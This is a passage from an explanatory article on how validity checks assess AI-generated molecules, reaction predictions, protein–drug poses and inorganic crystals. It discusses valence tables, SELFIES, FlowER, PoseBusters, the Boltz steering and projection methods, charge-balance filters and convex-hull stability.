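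Morehead and Cheng (2023), in *Geometry-Complete Diffusion for 3D Molecule Generation and Optimization*, reported that 5.2% of the molecules from their model, GCDM, passed this check, almost twice the rate for the real molecules. Since the real molecules all exist, a higher pass rate does not show that a model is better. The table's developers had tuned it to QM9, a set of molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, and small errors in guessing bond types add up in larger molecules. Nikitin's team found that developers were still adopting the check for new models in 2025.

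Griesbacher and colleagues replaced it with a method that uses a program called OpenBabel to infer the bonds, charges and aromatic rings from the atoms' positions, and then applies the corrected valence table. This passes 88.2% of the reference molecules. All the reference molecules are valid, so the other 11.8% are false rejections. The team could trace the causes by comparing the structures OpenBabel inferred with the known ones.

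| Problem | Share of all reference molecules |
|---|---|
| An atom appears to have too many bonds | 7.7% |
| An atom appears to have too few bonds | 6.0% |
| Rejected molecule has a charged atom | 6.0% |
| OpenBabel misses an aromatic ring system | 3.5% |
| RDKit cannot sanitise the result | 2.1% |

The rows overlap because a molecule can have several problems. The most common failure occurs when OpenBabel overlooks the positive charge on a nitrogen with four bonds, which is one bond more than the valence table allows for a neutral nitrogen. OpenBabel's own warnings help little, because they flag aromatic rings in only 1.3% of the molecules.

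False rejections also lower the scores of AI models. The group's own model, EBMol, scored 61.4% at its slowest and most careful setting. If the pipeline rejects good generated molecules as often as real ones, and accepts no bad ones, then about 70% of EBMol's molecules are good (0.614 ÷ 0.882). Nobody can check this directly, because a generated molecule has no known structure to compare with.

### Should a model be able to write an invalid molecule?

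Mario Krenn and colleagues instead designed SELFIES, a notation in which invalid molecules cannot occur. *Advanced deep learning methods for molecular property prediction* describes it as a completely robust alternative to SMILES. The SELFIES decoder tracks how many bonds each atom can still form. If a string specifies a double bond to fluorine, which can form only one bond, the decoder makes a single bond instead. Any sequence of SELFIES symbols therefore gives a molecule that satisfies the valence rules.

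Michael Skinnider of Ludwig Princeton argued in 2024 that forcing models to generate only valid molecules makes them worse. He studied language models that generate molecules as text and found that their invalid strings tend to be ones to which the model assigns a low probability, so discarding them removes many of the model's poorer guesses. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *The value of invalid outputs* (2024), he also found that forcing every output to be valid hampers learning and limits the range of molecules a model explores.

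A model with no strong prediction for how to finish a ring may pick symbols almost at random. If it writes in SMILES, the result will often be unreadable, and a program can discard it. SELFIES turns the same bad guess into a valid molecule, with nothing to distinguish it from the good ones.

Figures from a related task fit this explanation. In retrosynthesis, a model suggests starting materials for making a given molecule and ranks its suggestions. *ConfRetro* reports results for Graph2SMILES, the model whose reaction predictions often gained or lost atoms. Its first suggestion was a valid SMILES string 99.4% of the time, but only 74.9% of its top ten suggestions were valid. When a program predicted the reactions forwards, 76.7% of the first suggestions led back to the target molecule, compared with 34.9% of the top ten. So the suggestions to which the model assigned less confidence were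 more often invalid and more often wrong, although the study did not set out to test Skinnider's claim.

A model can produce more valid strings without producing better molecules. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compares SMILES with DeepSMILES, a variant designed to be easier for models to write. With DeepSMILES, 54.2% of the strings were valid, compared with 43.5% with SMILES. But the valid answers were about equally close to the correct ones, with average similarities of 0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES on a scale from 0 to 1.

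*How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) supports Skinnider on one point, reporting that general-purpose language models do worse when they write SELFIES than when they write SMILES. It also reports that they are poor at correcting their own invalid strings. The paper challenges Skinnider by repairing invalid strings instead of discarding them. Its method, SmiSelf, converts each one to SELFIES and back, so that the SELFIES rules fix any errors. All the results were valid, and scores on other measures stayed the same or improved.

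These findings are compatible if developers have different goals. A developer who can generate a million molecules loses little by discarding 100,000 invalid ones, and may gain if those were mostly bad guesses. But a developer who asks for one molecule that matches a description can't use an invalid string, so even a rough repair may help. In both cases, it seems better to let the model write ordinary SMILES and deal with errors afterwards than to train it on a notation that hides them.

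### Balancing atoms and electrons in reactions

A reaction predictor can return valid molecules that contain the wrong atoms, so the atoms on each side of the reaction must balance too. Chemists also count electrons, because a reaction moves electrons between atoms without creating or destroying them.

FlowER, the reaction model from Joung and colleagues, builds both rules into the way it represents molecules. It uses a table that the chemist Ivar Ugi devised in the 1970s, with one row and one column for each atom. The diagonal gives the number of electrons that each atom does not share, and the other cells give the order of the bond between two atoms. The table below shows a hydroxide ion, OH⁻, combining with a hydrogen ion, H⁺, to form water. Arrows mark the entries that change.

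| | O | First H | Second H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **O** | 6 → 4 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| **First H** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second H** | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entries add up to 8, the number of electrons involved, both before and after the reaction. The oxygen gives up two electrons to make a bond, which appears in two cells because both atoms share it. FlowER predicts only the changes to the entries and is built so that these add up to zero. The set of rows never changes, so no atom can appear or vanish.

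Rounding and aromatic bonds could still have upset the electron balance. FlowER works with fractions of electrons and rounds them at the end. If three entries are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2, which add up to 4, ordinary rounding gives 1, 1 and 1, and an electron disappears. FlowER uses a method that preserves the total, for example by rounding one entry up to 2. Counting an aromatic bond as 1.5 can produce too many electrons where rings join, just as it gave carbon a valence of 4.5 in GEOM-Drugs, so FlowER represents aromatic rings with alternating single and double bonds.

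FlowER can still give an atom the wrong valence, but about 95% of its predictions for single reaction steps were valid molecules, compared with 68.9% for Graph2SMILES. An optional correction that enforces rules such as carbon's four-bond limit adds a few percentage points.

The team also tested FlowER on 12 types of reaction that its training data lacked. For some types, its top-ranked pathway was correct more than 90% of the time, and for others it was never correct. After further training on 32 examples of each type, accuracy exceeded 80% for 11 of the 12. In a harder test on 22,000 patent reactions that fitted no known class, a quick search with FlowER found the recorded product for only 351.

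Sequence models can match FlowER's accuracy without its guarantee. *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* describes a test of Chemformer, which also writes products as text, on FlowER's data. Chemformer's top five answers included the correct product 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.13% for a larger version of FlowER.

When a model conserves atoms, chemists can use its output to calculate whether a reaction is likely to happen. They compare the energy of the atoms before and after the reaction, which makes sense only if the atoms are the same. Joung's team did this for a reaction that gives two products, and the calculations favoured the one that made up about 80% of the yield in experiments. Graph2SMILES also reached one of the products, but it gained or lost atoms along the way, which made the same calculation impossible.

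MIT reported that Connor Coley, one of FlowER's developers, called the model a proof of concept. Others have since adapted it. *EZSolver*, for instance, retrains FlowER to predict how enzymes carry out reactions. *Flow Matching for Reaction Pathway Generation* presents MolGEN, a separate model that also conserves atoms and electrons.

### What valence cannot see

Valence depends only on which atoms are bonded, so a molecule can pass a valence check with its atoms in impossible positions. Morehead and Cheng found that RDKit accepted 99.5% of the drug-like molecules from a model called GeoLDM, but only 38.3% also passed PoseBusters, a set of tests that covers bond lengths, angles, overlapping atoms and energy. Another model, GCDM, had a lower RDKit score, 95.5%, but 77.0% of its molecules passed PoseBusters.

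Valence checks also miss strain. Nikitin and colleagues used a quantum-chemistry program to move the atoms of each generated molecule into a nearby lower-energy arrangement, and measured how much energy this released. SemlaFlow and JODO have almost the same corrected valence scores, 96.9% and 96.3%, but the typical SemlaFlow molecule released 32.3 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4.7 for JODO.

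This test also depends on choosing the right method for calculating energy. The team used the same program that had produced the GEOM-Drugs shapes, so the dataset's own molecules released almost no energy. With a less accurate energy formula that needs less computation, the same molecules appeared strained by about 16 kilocalories per mole on average.

Even a relaxed molecule can be unstable. In a long chain of oxygen atoms, each atom has the correct two bonds, but such chains fall apart easily. Predicting this requires the energies of the possible products and the energy barriers to forming them.

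A valence check also doesn't show how to make a molecule. Valid starting materials may not react to form it. Of the top ten sets of starting materials suggested by ConfRetro's own model, 97.0% were valid, but a program that predicts reaction products predicted the target molecule for only 69.0%.

Valence checks don't detect toxicity, which depends on what a molecule does inside the body. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon and two hydrogens, and both pass every valence check, but drinking a small glass of methanol can cause blindness or death.

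## Are physically valid protein–drug structures also correct?

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. To improve such a drug, chemists need to know its pose, the position and shape it takes in the pocket. Measuring a pose with X-rays is slow, so they often predict it with a program.

Docking programs start with a known protein structure and search for the best pose of a small molecule, called the ligand. Co-folding models predict the structure of the protein and ligand together from the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. AlphaFold 3 is the best known, and open models include Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3.

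Researchers usually count a pose as accurate if it is within 2 ångströms (Å) of the experimental one. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. To measure how far apart the two poses are, a program squares the distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions, averages the squares and takes the square root. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) calls the 2 Å limit arbitrary.

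This average can be low even when the molecule is physically impossible. Suppose a model places 24 of a ligand's 25 atoms perfectly and the last one 5 Å from its correct position. The average distance is √(5²/25) = 1 Å, so the pose counts as accurate, even though at least one bond is more than twice its proper length.

### What PoseBusters tests

Buttenschoen's team wrote PoseBusters to catch such poses. It is the same set of tests that most of GeoLDM's molecules failed in the previous section. It first applies RDKit's sanitisation and checks that the pose has the same atoms and bonds as the intended molecule. The main geometric tests are below.

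| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Handedness, and arrangement around double bonds | Same as in the intended molecule |
| Bond lengths and angles | Between 75% of RDKit's lower limit and 125% of its upper limit |
| Aromatic rings and carbon–carbon double bonds | Every atom within 0.25 Å of a flat plane |
| Clashes within the ligand | Unbonded atoms no closer than 80% of RDKit's lower limit |
| Internal energy | At most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
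| Distance from the protein | More than 75% of the two atoms' combined van der Waals radii |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume, with each atom shrunk to 80% of its radius |

Handedness matters because a molecule and its mirror image have the same bonds but may fit a protein differently. An atom's van der Waals radius is roughly half the distance between the nuclei of two unbonded atoms of that element when they touch.

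The team set the limits loosely so that real structures would pass. For example, an earlier proposal capped the energy ratio at 7, which about 5% of ligands in crystal structures exceed. With a cap of 100, PoseBusters rejects only one structure in each of the team's two test sets. However, looser limits also let through more structures that should fail. A carbon–carbon bond of almost 1.9 Å would pass, although no chemist would expect to find one in a drug.

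### When accurate poses fail

A stricter clash test would reject many real structures. Buttenschoen and colleagues cite an earlier count by Verdonk's team, which found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality crystal structures. Some of these clashes may be small errors in the experimental coordinates, but a user who treats every clash as proof of a wrong pose would discard about a quarter of the structures.

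Metals can also cause false rejections. Some drugs attach directly to a metal ion, such as zinc, that helps the protein work. A nitrogen atom attached to zinc is about 2.1 Å from it. With typical van der Waals radii of 1.39 Å for zinc and 1.55 Å for nitrogen, the 75% rule would require at least 2.2 Å, so it would flag this accurate pose as a clash.

PoseBusters therefore uses covalent radii, which describe bonded atoms, for inorganic cofactors. This lowers the limit to about 1.4 Å. The accurate pose now passes, but so would one with the nitrogen only 1.6 Å from the zinc, which is much too close. An accurate pose could also still fail near the iron in haem, if the program treats haem as an organic cofactor and applies van der Waals radii to it.

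Drugs that form a chemical bond with the protein raise the same difficulty. A clash test has to make an exception for the bonded atoms, or it will reject every correct pose.

### The 2023 results

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning docking programs and two conventional ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on 85 well-known protein–ligand complexes. The table shows the five programs for which they give both figures.

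| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Deep learning | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Conventional | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Deep learning | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | Conventional | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Deep learning | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock had the most accurate poses, but Gold had the most that were both accurate and valid. TankBind's count of accurate poses fell from 50 to 5 when they also had to be valid. It often got the ligand's handedness wrong, while Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong. Conventional programs mostly avoid these errors because they turn the ligand only around bonds that can rotate, and penalise clashes as they search.

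The deep-learning programs had trained on many of the 85 complexes. On 308 newer complexes that none of them had seen, Vina produced an accurate and valid pose for 58%, Gold for 55% and DiffDock for 12%. Adjusting the ligand to lower its energy repaired many of the deep-learning poses, but DiffDock still trailed the two conventional programs, Vina and Gold.

Co-folding has since reversed the ranking on accuracy. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 Å on an updated version of the harder benchmark, compared with 38% for DiffDock. Given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 reaches 93% and Vina about 60%.

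### How often current models break the rules

Co-folding models still produce many impossible structures. In *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) generated five predictions for each of several hundred targets and counted a target as valid if at least one passed. The targets included sets from CASP, a regular structure-prediction competition.

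| Benchmark | Targets | Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 66 | 69.7% | 81.8% |
| CASP16 | 52 | 53.9% | 69.2% |
| PoseBusters, single protein chain | 134 | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| PoseBusters, several chains | 164 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| Boltz test set | 541 | 60.8% | 67.8% |

For half of the multi-chain PoseBusters targets, all five of Boltz-2's predictions broke a rule. AlphaFold 3 failed in this way on 26% of the CASP15 targets. Most violations were clashes between separate molecules in the complex, such as two protein chains, though OpenFold-3 also often reversed the handedness of a ligand.

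The cause is how these models represent molecules. Many earlier models built proteins from pieces that already had the right local geometry. The AlphaFold 3 family places every atom separately. This lets a model handle almost any ligand, but nothing in the representation prevents two atoms from overlapping.

These figures use the Boltz developers' own validity tests, which resemble PoseBusters. Qurat-ul-ain's team found a bug in the code that tests whether groups of atoms are flat. The bug had lowered Boltz's earlier published scores by wrongly failing some structures.

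The rate also depends on the ligands. In *AtomSteer*, Cai, Jäger and colleagues (2026) scored Boltz-2's highest-confidence prediction for each target. On 301 PoseBusters targets, 79.1% of predictions passed the PoseBusters checks. Only 51.0% passed on StereoBench, a set of 1,103 complexes that the team assembled, in which the ligand has a double bond whose attached groups can sit on the same side or on opposite sides.

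Some of these passes are automatic. PoseBusters ran 27 checks on each pose, including two on water and four on cofactors. If a prediction contains no water and the user has left out the cofactors, all six checks pass because there is nothing to test. About 45% of the complexes in the original PoseBusters benchmark have a cofactor within 4 Å of the ligand. If the file omits a zinc ion, a ligand placed where the ion belongs can pass. Including the known cofactors in the input lets the four cofactor checks test the ligand's position against them.

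### Steering during generation

Co-folding models usually turn random noise into a structure in 200 steps. The Boltz developers added a form of guidance called steering. At each step, a program scores the partly finished structure with seven penalties. They cover clashes, handedness, the arrangement and flatness of double bonds, distances within the ligand, overlap between identical chains, and broken bonds between chains. The program then moves the atoms slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty. It also runs several candidates in parallel and periodically favours those with lower penalties.

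Steering is a soft constraint, so a structure can still fail if the steering is too weak or the steps run out. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that steering took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as plain Boltz-2 and ran out of memory on nine large complexes, using a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes.

### The Gauss-Seidel projection, step by step

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection*, turn the same seven rules into a hard constraint. Their program takes the positions x̂ that the model predicts and looks for the nearest positions x that break no rule:

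minimise ½‖x − x̂‖², subject to C(x) = 0

Here C is a list of violations, one for each rule applied to each group of atoms. For a clash between atoms i and j in different molecules, the violation is the amount by which their distance falls short of 0.725 times their combined radii, or zero if they are far enough apart. One complex with 7,082 atoms has about 13 million such constraints. Solving them all at once would take too much memory, so the program handles them one at a time:

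1. Take the first constraint and measure its violation, Cⱼ.
2. Calculate the size of the correction, Δλⱼ = −(Cⱼ + αλⱼ) / (‖∇Cⱼ‖² + α). The gradient ∇Cⱼ gives the direction in which moving the atoms changes the violation fastest, λⱼ is the total of earlier corrections for this constraint, and α is a tiny number (10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷) that sets how much violation the program tolerates.
3. Move only the atoms in that constraint, by ∇Cⱼ · Δλⱼ.
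4. Go to the next constraint, using the new positions.
5. After the last constraint, start again from the first. The team makes 20 of these sweeps.

Suppose the model puts two carbon atoms from different molecules 2.00 Å apart. Each has a radius of 1.7 Å, so the minimum distance is 0.725 × 3.4 = 2.47 Å and the violation is 0.47 Å. Both atoms can move, so the squared gradient is 2 and each atom moves about 0.23 Å away from the other. This may stretch a bond in one of the molecules. A later constraint then shortens that bond, which is why the program needs several sweeps.

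In a test on one protein, α values of 10⁻⁴ or more left the atoms oscillating without reaching a valid structure.

Chen and colleagues also retrained Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2, with the projection in place, so the model learned to produce positions that stay accurate after correction. They could then cut the number of denoising steps from 200 to 2, which made predictions roughly ten times faster. The table compares versions of Boltz-1 on CASP15. The accuracy score measures how closely the distances between nearby atoms match those in the real structure, with 1 being a perfect match.

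| Version | Accuracy score | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.641 | 65% |
| 2 steps | 0.592 | 63% |
| 2 steps, then projection | 0.589 | 100% |
| 2 steps, then projection, after retraining | 0.632 | 100% |

Adding the projection without retraining raised validity from 63% to 100% but slightly lowered accuracy. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing validity.

### Correcting the structure while it forms

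Qurat-ul-ain's team avoided retraining by applying small corrections during the last 40 of the 200 steps, when the model has stopped adding noise. The model undoes about 92% of each correction in its next prediction, but the remainder accumulates. In the hardest cases they examined, the overlap in the model's own predictions fell by 80% over those 40 steps.

The timing of the corrections made a large difference. On targets where plain Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid structure, corrections during the noisy phase left only 2% of predictions valid, and a single correction at the very end left 22% valid. Repeated corrections at the end raised this to 90% but reduced accuracy. Corrections in the last 40 steps gave every target in all five benchmarks a valid structure, for both Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, and barely changed accuracy. They added at most 3.5% to the running time.

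AtomSteer also corrects the structure during generation, but it chooses a movement to suit each error. To fix a double bond, for example, it rotates the whole group of atoms on one side, because moving only the nearest atoms would distort the bonds around them. To remove a clash, it can shift the entire ligand without bending it. It discards many corrections that would make other violations worse. AtomSteer raised the share of valid poses on StereoBench from 51.0% to 93.4%.

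### Perfect validity, poor accuracy

None of these methods gives the model information about where the ligand binds, so a physically valid structure can still be inaccurate. In Chen and colleagues' CASP15 results, every steered Boltz-1 structure passed the validity checks (1.00±0.00), but only about 15% of the ligands (0.15±0.15) were within 2 Å of their experimental positions.

| Benchmark | Version of Boltz-1 | Valid | Ligands within 2 Å |
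|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | Plain | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| CASP15 | Steered | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| CASP15 | Projected | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| PoseBusters | Plain | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| PoseBusters | Steered | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| PoseBusters | Projected | 1.00 | 0.61 |

CASP15 has few ligands (Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues could score only 12 targets), so the differences in accuracy between its three rows may be due to chance. The PoseBusters rows are stronger evidence. Steering more than tripled the share of valid structures there but did not change the share of accurate ligands.

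This is because the corrections are small. On the PoseBusters set, the projection moved atoms by an average of 0.19 Å. That is enough to separate two overlapping atoms, but a ligand that starts 6 Å from its true position will still be about 6 Å away.

A score of 100% also means less when the test and the correction use the same rules. Chen and colleagues measured validity with the same seven kinds of constraint that their projection enforces, so the score mainly shows that the projection worked. Cai and colleagues applied the projection to Boltz-2 without retraining, and 87.1% of the resulting StereoBench poses passed PoseBusters. Even small differences in thresholds can change the result, since two carbon atoms 2.50 Å apart satisfy the 0.725 rule but fail PoseBusters, which requires 2.55 Å.

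Steering can occasionally make a good prediction worse. For one target, 7p5t, the best of plain Boltz-2's five poses was 1.37 Å from the experimental one. After steering, all five poses put the end of the ligand outside the channel where it belongs, and the best was 11.16 Å away. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues suggest that steering, by favouring candidates with low penalties, concentrated the predictions on a low-penalty pose that was wrong. On average, though, they found no clear difference in accuracy between plain and steered Boltz-2.

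Cai and colleagues' figures for StereoBench make it possible to work out how many poses were valid, accurate, both or neither.

| | Plain Boltz-2 | With AtomSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and accurate | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Valid but inaccurate | 15.3% | 32.7% |
| Accurate but invalid | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Neither | 21.5% | 2.6% |

AtomSteer clearly helped, raising the share of poses that are both valid and accurate from 36% to 61%. But the share of valid poses in the wrong place also doubled, and the share of accurate poses, valid or not, rose only from 63.2% to 64.7%.

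AtomSteer also made the test less informative. With plain Boltz-2, 70% of valid poses were accurate, compared with 56% of invalid ones, so passing was weak evidence that a pose was accurate. With AtomSteer, the figures were 65% and 61%. Only about 70 poses were still invalid, and when repairs let nearly every pose pass, the test is little help in deciding which ones to trust.

On 177 complexes released after Boltz-2's training data ended, accuracy fell for every method, but AtomSteer's advantage over ordinary steering in double-bond angles stayed at about 19 percentage points. The ligand's description includes the correct arrangement of each double bond, so a program can enforce it even on a complex the model has never seen. The model still has to predict the ligand's position in the protein, which is not in the input.

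### Destroying the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested whether co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They made three kinds of changes to the amino acids that touch the ligand. "Removal" replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the pocket lost most of its contacts with the ligand. "Packing" replaced them with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the pocket. "Inversion" replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

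They applied each change to 285 complexes and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3. With each change, more than half of the poses that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly stayed in place. The model's confidence scores did not reliably flag these errors. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% still matched the original pose, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins.

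The team attributes this partly to the models' inputs. A co-folding model receives a list of related proteins, which helps it predict the overall shape. Changing about ten of a protein's several hundred amino acids probably won't change this list, so much of the input stays the same and the model gives a similar answer.

The team simulated the movement of the atoms to find out where the ligand should have gone in one protein, CDK2, which binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP.

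| CDK2 binding site | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| Removal | 0.42 |
| Packing | 0.00 |
| Inversion | 0.00 |

The simulations weaken the removal result as evidence against the models. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and has plenty of room in the stripped pocket, so a model that leaves it there may be partly right. In the other two cases, ATP was never bound in the simulations.

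A geometry test would catch only some of these errors. Stripping the pocket creates empty space, so a ligand that stays in place has fewer atoms to collide with, and the team saw no obvious clashes in the stripped CDK2 site. Packing and inversion often put large side chains where the ligand had been. Several of those predictions contained overlapping atoms, and PoseBusters would probably reject them. In others, the ligand and the new side chains both fit, so the structure can pass.

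Errors involving electric charge are easier to miss. ATP is negatively charged and binds to a positively charged part of CDK2. The team replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, which the protein should repel. All four models tested (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) initially left the altered molecule in almost the same place. As the team added more positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two barely moved it. None of the predictions had clashes or distorted geometry, yet in the simulations the molecule never stayed bound. PoseBusters calculates the ligand's energy without the protein, so it does not measure whether the protein attracts or repels the ligand.

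Models can also err in the opposite direction. The team added methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule, which made it larger and removed the hydrogen bonds that held it in an enzyme. In the simulations, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound with a probability of 0.81, and glucose with three or more was never bound. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which was probably too soon. Boltz-1 still placed the fully methylated sugar close to the original site. Neither model's predictions had obvious clashes, so a geometry test would have given no grounds for rejecting either.

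## Can charge balance and thermodynamics screen AI-proposed materials?

In inorganic crystals such as salts and oxides, attraction between opposite charges often holds the structure together, so one of the main checks is based on charge. A crystal repeats a small box of atoms, called the unit cell, in every direction. A generative model therefore has to supply only the cell's shape and the element and position of each atom in it.

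Developers usually screen AI-proposed materials with up to four filters. They reject crystals whose atoms are too close together and formulas whose charges can't balance. They then compare the crystal's energy with the energies of competing materials, and may also test whether small vibrations would make it collapse. *Crystalyse* (2025) describes an AI agent that runs part of this sequence by itself. It checks the charges, generates a structure, looks for overlapping atoms and estimates the energy with an AI force field. This is a model trained to imitate quantum calculations of energies and forces. It gives no uncertainty for its estimates, so a user can't tell a reliable one from a poor one.

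### Minimum distances

*FamilySpace* (2026) uses a common limit, accepting a crystal if no two atoms are closer than 0.5 Å. This rules out very little, since even the atoms in a hydrogen molecule, which has one of the shortest chemical bonds, are 0.74 Å apart. Neighbouring ions in table salt are 2.8 Å apart, so a salt crystal squeezed to a third of its normal spacing would still pass. *FamilySpace* also applies the test after a force field has moved the atoms to a lower-energy arrangement, which can hide overlaps in the model's original output.

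In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, Song, Law and Cheng (2026) measured how much such limits miss by damaging real crystals. They compressed or expanded the cells, shifted atoms at random, or swapped ions. A 0.5 Å limit caught 1.6% of 2,024 damaged crystals, and a 0.7 Å limit caught 3.2%. A charge check caught none because the damage left every formula unchanged.

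The team then had AI agents search for better rules, and eight remained after two million trials. The simplest requires the distance between a positive and a negative ion to be at least 0.735 times the sum of their usual radii. For table salt, this makes the minimum distance about 2.1 Å instead of 0.5 Å. The table shows results for crystals that the agents had not used to set the limits.

| Rules applied | Damaged crystals caught | Real crystals rejected |
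|---|---|---|
| Scaled minimum distance | 28.9% | 0.8% |
| Six rules | 70.0% | 8.3% |
| All eight rules | 91.1% | 18.2% |

The full set of checks catches most of the errors the team introduced but also rejects almost a fifth of real crystals. AI models may make different errors from these.

### Which formulas balance

An oxidation state is the charge an atom would have if the electrons in each bond belonged entirely to the atom that attracts them more strongly. The standard program for checking them is SMACT. Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, describe how it works:

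1. Reduce the formula to its simplest ratio.
2. Look up the oxidation states that each element can have.
3. Search for a combination of states in which the charges add up to zero.
4. Check that the elements that attract electrons more strongly have the more negative charges.

Magnesium oxide, MgO, passes the charge-balance check because magnesium is +2 and oxygen is −2. Mg₂O fails because its charges add up to 2 × 2 − 2 = +2, and neither element has another allowed state that would balance them. Manganese has several states, so MnO, MnO₂ and Mn₂O₇ all pass, with manganese at +2, +4 and +7.

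Current generators rarely fail the charge-balance test. Mastej and colleagues tested 10,000 formulas from each of six models and found that 93–97% balanced, compared with 96.5% for MP-20, a standard set of training crystals. The formulas that failed were almost as stable as those that passed. Their median energies, by the measure explained below, differed by only 0.011 electronvolts (eV) per atom.

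### Why the charge rule rejects real materials

In a metal, many electrons move through the whole crystal instead of belonging to particular atoms. Brass contains copper and zinc, which both normally have positive oxidation states, so their charges can't add up to zero. SMACT therefore has an option to accept any formula made only of metals, and *FamilySpace* also exempts such formulas. The exemption keeps brass from being rejected, but it also allows any other combination of metals in any proportion.

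Mixed-valence compounds, in which atoms of one element have different oxidation states, cause another kind of false rejection. In magnetite, Fe₃O₄, one iron is +2 and the other two are +3, which balances the −8 from the four oxygens. SMACT's basic procedure gives every atom of an element the same state, so it can't balance the formula, which would require a charge of +8/3 on each iron. *Adaptable Method for Crystal Design across Diverse Constraints and Objectives* (2024) assigns a state to each atom separately, which lets magnetite pass.

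The result also depends on how many oxidation states the program allows. SMACT's longest list has 490 entries for 93 elements, and users can shorten it by removing each element's rare states. Mastej and colleagues tested the effect on perovskites, a large family of crystals that includes some solar-cell materials.

| | Longest list | Shortest list |
|---|---|---|
| Oxidation states allowed | 490 | 81 |
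| Perovskite formulas accepted | 11,091 | 781 |
| Known perovskites rejected | 9.3% | 65.1% |

The shortest list allows only one oxidation state per element, so it can't accept both FeO and Fe₂O₃, two common iron oxides. But its results are a better guide to stability. Across the six generators, 65% of the formulas it rejected were more than 0.1 eV per atom above their most stable competitors in energy, compared with 38% of those it accepted.

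### Energy above the hull

A charge-balanced formula can still describe an unstable crystal. Researchers usually use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, to compare the crystal's energy with that of competing phases.

The stability of compounds of two elements, A and B, can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of B atoms, from 0 for pure A to 1 for pure B. The vertical axis is the compound's energy per atom relative to the pure elements, which are both at zero. A compound that releases energy when it forms is below zero. The convex hull is the path of a string stretched tight under all the points, from pure A to pure B. It touches the stable compounds and runs in straight lines between them. A compound above the hull can release energy by separating into the substances at the two ends of the line beneath it.

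Suppose the only known compound is AB, at −1.00 eV per atom, and a model proposes A₃B at −0.40. A quarter of the atoms in A₃B are B, which puts it halfway between pure A and AB, where the string is at −0.50. A₃B is therefore 0.10 eV per atom above the hull. The corresponding reaction gives the same answer:

A₃B → AB + 2A

The four atoms on the left have a total energy of 4 × −0.40 = −1.60 eV. On the right, AB has 2 × −1.00 = −2.00 eV and pure A has none. The reaction releases 0.40 eV, or 0.10 eV per atom.

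Many developers accept materials up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, because real crystals are often slightly above it. Of the experimentally recorded crystals in data that Song and colleagues analysed, 41.7% were metastable, meaning that they persist although a more stable alternative exists. The tolerance also allows for error in the energies. AI force fields can be wrong by a few hundredths of an eV per atom, according to Mastej and colleagues.

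The answer also depends on knowing all the competing phases. If A₃B had an energy of −0.60 instead, it would be below the string and count as a newly discovered stable compound. If someone then found A₂B at −0.90, the string would pass through −0.675 at A₃B's position, leaving A₃B 0.075 above the hull even though its energy had not changed.

### Testing the vibrations

The fourth filter tests whether a crystal returns to its original shape after a small disturbance. Atoms in a crystal vibrate in coordinated patterns called phonons. A program calculates the forces that result from moving the atoms slightly and uses them to work out the frequency of each pattern.

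A weight on a spring has a frequency proportional to √(k/m), where m is the weight's mass and k is the spring's stiffness. If k is negative, the spring pushes the weight further away instead of pulling it back, and the frequency is imaginary. Likewise, an imaginary frequency in a crystal means that some movement of the atoms would lower the crystal's energy.

Song and colleagues found imaginary frequencies in 35.6% of the crystals on the convex hull that had published phonon data. If the phonon calculations are right, each crystal with imaginary frequencies has a more stable arrangement of the same atoms that was missing from the hull.

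Phonon tests can also reject real materials, because the usual calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero. The cubic form of barium titanate shows imaginary frequencies in such calculations, but it exists above about 120 °C, where atomic motion stabilises it.

### GNoME's stable crystals

Most hull calculations also treat crystals as perfectly ordered. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same sites at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed chloride. A DFT calculation requires a definite element at each site, so researchers usually arrange the two in a regular pattern.

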